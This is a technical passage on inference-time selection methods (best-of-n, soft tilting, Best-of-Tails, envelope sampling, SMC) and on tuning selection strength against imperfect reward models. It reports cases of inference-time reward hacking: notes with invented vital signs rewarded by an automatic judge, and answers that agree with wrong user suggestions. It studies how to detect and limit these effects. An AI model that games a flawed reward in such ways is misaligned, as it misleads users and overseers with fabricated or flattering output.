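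The two error measures also correspond to different assumptions about the reward model. Multiplying every score by ten leaves ε_pw unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. Small random errors in the scores of nearly equal answers barely affect the squared error but reverse the order of many pairs. Sriraman and Block prove that, if true rewards are unbounded, a small ε_pw cannot guarantee a good expected reward for any method, because comparisons do not measure how much better one answer is than another. When rewards have only two levels, the win rate is ½ plus half the gain in the success rate, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal in this case.

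Win rate is a sensible measure for a chat assistant whose users compare answers side by side. Expected reward is a better measure when the size of a mistake matters, as in medical advice. For example, a rule that gives a slightly better answer 95% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time has a win rate of 95%.

### What softening gains and costs

Soft best-of-n offers a compromise, because a finite β reduces the influence of the highest scores. Aminian and colleagues bound its regret against a rule that always returns a truly best output. They measure the proxy's error by

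ε_β = (1/β)·log E_P[ exp( β·(r − r*)² ) ],

which is the mean squared error when β is near 0 and approaches the largest squared error as β grows. Let C_proxy be 1 divided by the base probability of the proxy's top-scoring outputs, and C_true the same for the truly best outputs. With unlimited candidates, the regret is at most

√ε_β·( √C_proxy + √C_true ) + log(C_true)/β.

For best-of-n, the last term disappears, but ε_β becomes the largest squared error. If the proxy is wrong by 1 on one output in 10,000 and exact on the rest, √ε_β is 0.05 at β = 5, 0.34 at β = 10, and 1 for best-of-n. Softening therefore helps most when large errors are rare.

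When the proxy is exact, only log(C_true)/β remains, because the target does not always choose the best output. The target's objective value is at least that of a policy that returns only the best outputs, and that policy's KL divergence from the base model is log C_true. The target's expected reward is therefore at most log(C_true)/β below the maximum. If the best outputs have a base probability of 1%, this bound is 0.92 at β = 5 and 0.46 at β = 10.

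These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they do not prove that soft best-of-n has the lower regret. The bounds are also loose. In the example with rare errors, they exceed 1, the largest possible regret, even if C_proxy and C_true are both only 100.

### Letting the scores choose the rule

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between exponential and linear weights separately for each prompt. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and give each candidate the weight

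( 1 + (α−1)·β·r )^( 1/(α−1) ).

As α approaches 1, this weight becomes exp(βr), the weight used in soft best-of-n. At α = 2, it is 1 + βr, which is linear in the reward. With β = 10, an answer with reward 1 gets 148 times the weight of an answer with reward 0.5 under soft best-of-n, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times at α = 2.

To choose α, they estimate how the best scores approach the maximum. The Hill estimator averages log( (1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_(i)) ) over the top K = √n candidates, where r_(i) is the i-th highest reward. Call the result κ. It is 1 for uniform rewards, smaller when scores near the maximum are rare, and larger when they are common. (The paper calls the last case a heavy tail, which is different from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.) Then

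α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ over all prompts. When high scores are rare, the rule selects aggressively to find them. When they are common, it becomes cautious.

Hsu and colleagues tested this with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and on general instructions where a second reward model supplied the true reward. They report that best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually declined, that the chi-squared rule levelled off early, and that Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the chi-squared rule without declining.

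The theoretical case for choosing α this way is less convincing. The shape of the proxy's scores does not show whether the high scores are accurate, and two reward models with identical scores can have very different errors. Because κ₀ is the median, half of the prompts get an α of at least 1.5 even if the reward model is perfect.

The linear end of the formula is also weaker than InferenceTimePessimism, which adjusts λ to the candidates. With the fixed weight 1 + βr, an output can become at most 1/m times as likely as it was under the base model, where m is the base model's mean reward. If m is 0.5, no β can more than double an output's probability. The authors warn that the Hill estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates and can mislead when the scores form several clusters.

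### Correcting the reward before tilting

Every rule so far takes the proxy as given. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask which outputs experts should label so that a corrected proxy is safe to optimize. If the labelled outputs come from a distribution ρ, the loss in the true KL-regularized objective is at most

(β/2)·K·Var_ρ(r* − r),

where r is the corrected reward. K is the largest density ratio, relative to ρ, of any target on the path between the one built from r and the one built from r*. Labelling ordinary base outputs makes K large when a target favours rare outputs, so this is again a problem of coverage.

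Envelope sampling assumes that the true reward and the corrected reward are both close to the original proxy. It takes the highest probability each output could have under any target built from a reward this close to the proxy, then rescales these values to sum to 1. In practice, one can draw outputs from the original proxy's target and accept the less probable ones more often.

The researchers tested the method on clinical notes, using a language model instead of a physician as the reference. The original automatic judge rewarded complete documentation, which encouraged notes with invented vital signs. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the note-writing model was then trained against the revised judge. Before training, 1.6% of its notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, the share was 19.8% when the eight labelled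 notes came from the base model and 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

A second experiment computed the target exactly, which removed sampling error. A model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model alone was wrong 3.1% of the time, but tilting towards the judge at β = 4 raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on base-model answers left the error above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and revealed nothing about the judge's mistake. With 256 labels from envelope sampling instead, the error fell to 2.1%. A weaker tilt towards the uncorrected judge would probably have done no better than the model's own 3.1%.

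## How should selection strength be set and checked?

The cheapest approach is to start with proxy scores and then use true-reward labels. Proxy scores are enough to determine which targets a given number of candidates can reach and how far a selection rule misses them, but labels are needed to determine whether a target is worth reaching.

### Steps 1 and 2: score a pilot pool and try out each β

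For each prompt in a representative set, a pool of K candidates should be drawn and scored with the reward model. The pool approximates the base model P, so K should be much larger than n, the number of candidates per request in normal use. With K = 10n, about ten candidates in the pool come from the top 1/n of the ranking, the part that matters most to best-of-n.

For each β under consideration, give candidate i its share of the weight, p_i = exp(βr_i)/Σ exp(βr_j), and compute three estimates for the target T:

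- mean reward: Σ p_i·r_i
- KL divergence from P: log K + Σ p_i·log p_i
- ESS: 1/Σ p_i².

Trying another β doesn't require scoring the candidates again. *Quasi-Newton Sequential Monte Carlo* (2022) makes the same point about choosing temperatures in Bayesian statistics, where each evaluation can require a lot of computation.

Suppose a pool of 100 contains the three answers from the running example in exactly their base proportions, 75, 20 and 5. The last column of the table gives the smallest batch from which any selection rule could reproduce the target.

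| β | Mean reward | KL | ESS (of 100) | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.02 | 94 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.206 | 0.14 | 68 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.464 | 0.93 | 17 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.788 | 2.70 | 5.5 | 62 |

At β = 8 the ESS is close to 5 because nearly all the weight is on the five copies of the best answer. Elvira and Martino mention a stricter alternative, 1 divided by the largest share of the weight. If one of 16 candidates has half the weight and the other 15 split the rest equally, the ESS is 3.75 but the alternative is 2.

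None of these estimates can detect outputs that are missing from the pool. If none of the K candidates is of a certain kind, the base probability of that kind could still be as high as about 3/K, at 95% confidence. A pool of 1,000 can therefore miss an excellent answer that the base model gives once in 500 attempts. The KL estimate cannot exceed log K, so a value close to log K shows only that the target is far from the base model, not how far.

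### Step 3: check that the target is within reach

If the estimated KL is above log n, no selection rule can reach the target with n candidates. A KL below log n doesn't guarantee that n candidates are enough. At β = 4, the KL is 0.93, which is below log n for n = 4 candidates (1.39), but matching the target takes 15.

A second check is to compare the target's mean reward with that of best-of-n on the same pool. No rule for choosing among n candidates has a higher expected proxy reward than best-of-n, so none can match a target whose mean reward is higher. Best-of-4 has a mean reward of 0.239, which rules out β = 4. The check doesn't rule out β = 2, even though four candidates contain the best answer slightly too rarely to match that target and five are needed.

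When the target is out of reach, lowering β takes no extra computation but gives up some proxy reward. Adding candidates works if the shortfall is small, but each extra nat of KL multiplies the number needed by at least about 2.7. For large shortfalls, improving the proposals is better, for instance with a better prompt or by resampling during generation. A new prompt changes P, and therefore the target, unless the weights correct for the difference.

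### Step 4: choose the rule

The choice of sampling method depends mainly on what the scores mean. If the gaps between scores are meaningful, soft best-of-n and its version with exponential noise are good choices because they use those gaps. If only the ranking is trustworthy, best-of-n is suitable because it ignores the gaps. Picking at random from the top 1/M does too, and it also limits the damage from a few bad outputs at the very top. Rejection sampling is exact, but it is practical only if the maximum reward is known and the acceptance rate is not too low. SMC makes sense when the target is beyond log n and an intermediate scorer has been checked against finished outputs.

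### Step 5: correct β for a finite batch

Soft best-of-n undershoots when it runs at the target's own β, so it should run at a higher one. In the binary example, the base model succeeds half the time and exp(β) = 3, so the target succeeds 75% of the time. If k of four candidates are successes, soft best-of-4 returns one of them with probability

k·exp(β) / ( k·exp(β) + 4 − k ).

If a batch contains k successes, the selected candidate is a success with probability 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1 for k = 0 to 4, respectively. These values of k have probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, so the overall success rate is 0.694.

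Raising β from 1.10 to 1.49, so that exp(β) is about 4.43, brings the success rate to 0.75. Best-of-4 would overshoot at 0.9375, the highest rate any rule can achieve with four candidates. Best-of-2 reaches exactly 0.75 with half as many candidates, but only because a whole number of candidates happens to produce this target rate.

The success rate is the only number needed here because the reward has only two levels. These rules all treat outputs with equal rewards the same, so successes keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model, and so do failures. The success rate therefore determines the whole distribution, and matching it also matches the KL.

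With graded rewards, two distributions can have the same mean reward and still differ. The table shows soft best-of-4 on the three answers at various sampler settings, for a target with β = 2.

| Sampler's β | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL(Q‖P) | KL(Q‖T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.591, 0.212, 0.197) | 0.206 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.664, 0.220, 0.116) | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| 4 | (0.594, 0.243, 0.164) | 0.184 | 0.102 | 0.005 |
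| 6 | (0.548, 0.271, 0.180) | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.010 |
| 7 | (0.530, 0.287, 0.183) | 0.206 | 0.157 | 0.016 |

Matching the KL takes a β of about 6, and matching the expected reward takes about 7, but β = 4 comes closer to the target than either. A batch of four contains the best answer only 18.5% of the time, so matching the expected reward requires returning the mediocre second answer too often.

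A better criterion for graded rewards is the objective itself, E_Q(r) − KL(Q‖P)/β, with β fixed at the target's value. By the loss identity, the setting with the highest objective also has the smallest KL(Q‖T). One can estimate the objective by treating the pool as the base model, drawing many batches of n from it with replacement, and averaging each candidate's probability of selection. This takes no further calls to either model.

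### Step 6: tune against true-reward labels

Everything so far aims at the target defined by the proxy reward. If the proxy is wrong, a different target may be better, and finding it requires true-reward labels. A developer with enough labels can tune the rule's own n or β directly and skip step 5, because the labels already reflect what the rule does with a finite batch. Step 5 still matters if β must correspond to a specific KL penalty, for example when the sampler is meant to imitate a model trained with that penalty.

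HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looks for the setting at which more selection stops raising the expected true reward. It needs a proxy score and a true reward for each response in a sample, but no access to the language model's probabilities. It works in three steps:

1. Replace each proxy score by its quantile u in the sample, and pair it with the true reward.
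2. Write the derivative of expected true reward with respect to the rule's parameter as an average over the sample.
3. Find where this derivative is zero, by bisection or Newton's method, and for best-of-n round the answer to a whole number.

With Q(u) again for the mean true reward at quantile u, the conditions are:

- Best-of-n: ∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.
- Best-of-Poisson: the average of Q(u)·( u − 1 + u/(μu+1) ) over the returned outputs is zero.
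- Soft best-of-n: the covariance between true reward and u within a batch, computed with the selection probabilities and averaged over many batches, is zero.

The last condition means that β should rise as long as higher-ranked candidates in the same batch tend to be truly better. The theorem in the paper's main text instead uses the covariance over all returned outputs, which is correct for an exact tilt but not for soft best-of-n with finite n. The appendix derives the correct version. The resulting β multiplies the quantile, not the raw reward, so it can't be used in exp(βr).

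In the paper's toy example, the true reward is proportional to u¹²·(1−u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. The expected true reward of best-of-n is proportional to n/((n+12)(n+13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. On a scale where the best output has reward 1, the expected reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for 12 or 13 candidates, and 0.27 for 100.

Another experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the top-scoring ones. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned β had about 10% more expected reward than best-of-n, even when the reversal affected only the top 5%. A more realistic test used small proxy reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, whose scores counted as the true reward. Whenever true reward rose and then fell, a tuned n, μ or β avoided the fall. When the proxy was wrong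 throughout, the best β was zero.

That test used 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts, or about ten million pairs of scores, which only an automatic judge could supply. The judge's mistakes become part of the "true" reward, and HedgeTune cannot detect them.

It is safer to compute and inspect the whole curve than to rely on finding a zero, because the zero may be a minimum, and there may be several zeros if Q(u) turns more than once. The paper's guarantee of a single peak does not cover soft best-of-n, for which simple estimates were numerically unstable.

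### A cap tested on held-out labels

For best-of-n, the whole curve is easy to compute. Gui and colleagues sort the K labelled candidates for a prompt from lowest to highest proxy score, and weight the true reward of the j-th by

C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the probability that candidate j is the best of n drawn from the pool without replacement. The weighted sum is an unbiased estimate of the expected true reward for every n up to K, so one labelled pool covers all these values.

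The highest point of an estimated curve tends to be high partly by chance, so they split the prompts in half and test the choice on separate data. On one half, they check whether the top four of 32 responses are less accurate on average than all 32. If so, they cap n at whichever of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 gives the highest accuracy. Otherwise, they leave n at 32. They measure the gain on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

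Over all 65 combinations of reward model and task, the cap raised held-out accuracy by 0.85 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Nearly all of this gain came from the six failing combinations on programming tasks described earlier, which improved by an average of 9.2 points. Soft best-of-n on quantiles, with β tuned on the same half, gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on those six. The cap therefore works about as well as a tuned β and generates fewer candidates.

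The accuracy of the top four was also a good warning sign, separating the cases in which a cap clearly helped from the others with an AUC of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly did nearly as well, at 0.972. The spread of the highest proxy scores, which needs no labels, had an AUC of only 0.355, so a developer can't use the shape of the scores as a substitute for labels.

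As with any experiment on K candidates, the results cannot rule out a fall in true reward when n is larger than K.

### Predicting the gain from repeated human ratings

Sometimes a developer wants to know whether selection is worthwhile before building a large pool. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the gain from a few hundred items that several people have rated. If d is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base distribution, the predicted gain in human rating is

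A·√d + B·d.

Let J be the human rating minus its mean, and Z the proxy score rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

A = √2·E(JZ), and B = E(JZ²) − (2/3)·E(JZ)·E(Z³).

These come from expanding the gain for a small tilt s = β·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy. The mean rating rises by E(JZ)·s + E(JZ²)·s²/2, and d grows like s²/2 + E(Z³)·s³/3. Solving the second expression for s and substituting into the first gives the formula. A measures how well proxy and rating agree overall. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off.

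With a perfect proxy in the binary example, A is 0.707 and B is 0. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.131 nats, at which the formula predicts a gain of 0.256 in the success rate. The true gain is 0.25. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.459 nats, at which the formula predicts a gain of 0.479, while the true gain is 0.4375.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the items in several collections of rated texts, then used them to predict the gain on the rest. In three of the four rows below, one human rater served as the proxy and the other raters supplied the rating to predict. The errors are averages at d = 0.10 and are given in each collection's own rating units.

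| Texts and proxy | Actual gain | Error with A and B | Error with A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human proxy | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, human proxy | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, human proxy | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

More flexible statistical methods did about equally well with the same data. The formula's main advantage is that it takes little work. Rating 300 items a second time takes 300 judgments, and the same ratings can be used to test several proxies.

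The main weakness is that the experiments mostly stayed within 0.10 nats, while best-of-2 with continuous rewards is already at 0.193. For normally distributed rewards, 0.10 nats corresponds to a β of only 0.45 when rewards are measured in standard deviations. The experiments also tilted a pool of items from many prompts at once, which can shift probability towards easy prompts, whereas best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt. So the method can give some indication of whether mild selection is likely to help, but it cannot be used to set n. A few extreme proxy scores can also ruin the estimate of B. Making 1% of the stories' scores far too high produced estimates of B that no longer tracked the original ones.

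### Step 7: settings and checks for SMC

*Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) gives n/2 as the usual ESS threshold that triggers resampling. Resampling less often preserves more lines of descent but continues computation on poor particles for longer. Caution is needed when scores are noisy. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, which covers resampling without a reward model, warns that one brief drop in entropy could make all the particles copies of a flawed solution.

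The ESS can also set the size of the steps in tempering. *PASOA* (2024), which credits the method to Jasra and colleagues (2011), gives the procedure. With particles at the current β, find the increase γ for which

( Σ exp(γr_i) )² / Σ exp(2γr_i) = ESS_min,

where ESS_min is a floor chosen by the user. Raise β by γ, resample, make random changes to the copies that preserve the current target, and repeat. If the whole remaining increase keeps the ESS above the floor, go straight to the final β and stop.

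*On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (2013) shows that under mild conditions the effective sample size (ESS) falls continuously as the step γ grows, so bisection can find the step that gives the chosen ESS. *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) explains that ESS/n estimates 1/(1 + χ²) between one target and the next, so holding the ESS fixed makes every step cover a similar distance. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, ESS/n is exp(−γ²). An ESS floor of n/2 then allows steps of 0.83, and reaching β = 6 takes eight steps, compared with 19 for a floor of 0.9n.

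If the particles carry unequal weights from one step to the next, the ordinary ESS measures all the unevenness since the last resampling. An ESS already close to the floor would then force a tiny step, even if the next target were very near. *Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* (2015) therefore discusses a conditional ESS, which measures only the unevenness the new step adds. With either version, the user doesn't know in advance how many steps or how much computation the run will need.

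This adaptation does not change the final target, because the increases always add up to the chosen β. Kim's VGAS, which adapts the resampling temperature to the spread of the rewards, does change it.

Another check that takes little compute is to label each particle at the start, let copies inherit the label, and count the distinct labels left at the end. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) describes how resampling resets the weights to equal, so the effective sample size (ESS) is informative only before resampling and cannot replace this count. A low count shows that the result depends heavily on early scores, but not whether those scores were right.

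The other check is to repeat the whole run with different random seeds and compare the results, including the estimate Ẑ of the normalizer. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) compared eight seeds to choose how many particles to keep. Keeping more reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 0.711 to 0.073 nats but took 4.4 times the computing time. Golowich and colleagues' bound implies that the total variation distance from the target is at most 0.1 if Ẑ is off by 20% on average.

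Disagreement between runs is a clear sign of trouble, but agreement is only weak evidence that selection is working. In the example with one special answer in a million, ten batches of 1,000 candidates would all miss it 99% of the time and agree perfectly. A more demanding test runs the same settings on a task whose target is easy to sample, such as the prompt-switching task of Golowich and colleagues.

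### Settings that are right only on average

A single β can be far too strong for one prompt and too weak for another. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another, the targets at β = 1 are 0.125 and 2 nats from the base model. Selecting among four candidates can move the distribution at most log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, so it cannot reach the second target, even though the average of the two targets, 1.06 nats, is below that limit. It is therefore worth checking separately for each prompt in the pilot pool whether the target can be reached.

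True quality varies in the same way. When Eurus-7B was the reward model for programming, the accuracy of the selected code at 32 candidates was 1.1 points below its peak if Llama-3-8B wrote the code, and 17.8 points below if Claude 3 Haiku did. A cap on the number of candidates tuned on a mixture of the two models' code would not suit either model.

In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, the best of four β values for safe completion was 2 with noisy object positions, 8 with an over-responsive arm and 16 with an unresponsive one. Scores were divided by their typical spread within a decision before β was applied, so differences in scale don't explain why the best β varied. Averages over all 60 tasks also hid large losses. Raising n from 1 to 75 slightly reduced violations overall, but on a banana-placing task with the unresponsive arm, violations rose from 40% at n = 5 to 80% at n =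 50. The researchers picked this task after seeing the results, and each percentage comes from ten episodes.

They also tried adjusting the relative weights of safety and progress in the score. On one group of hard tasks, this raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across the 57 tasks not used for fitting, the same weights raised the safe completion rate only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and a similar adjustment for the unresponsive arm made both safety and completion worse.

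Setting β separately for each prompt would require true-reward labels for every prompt, which defeats the purpose of a proxy. A workable compromise is to tune β by task type and base model, with enough labelled prompts in each group to test the setting on held-out data.
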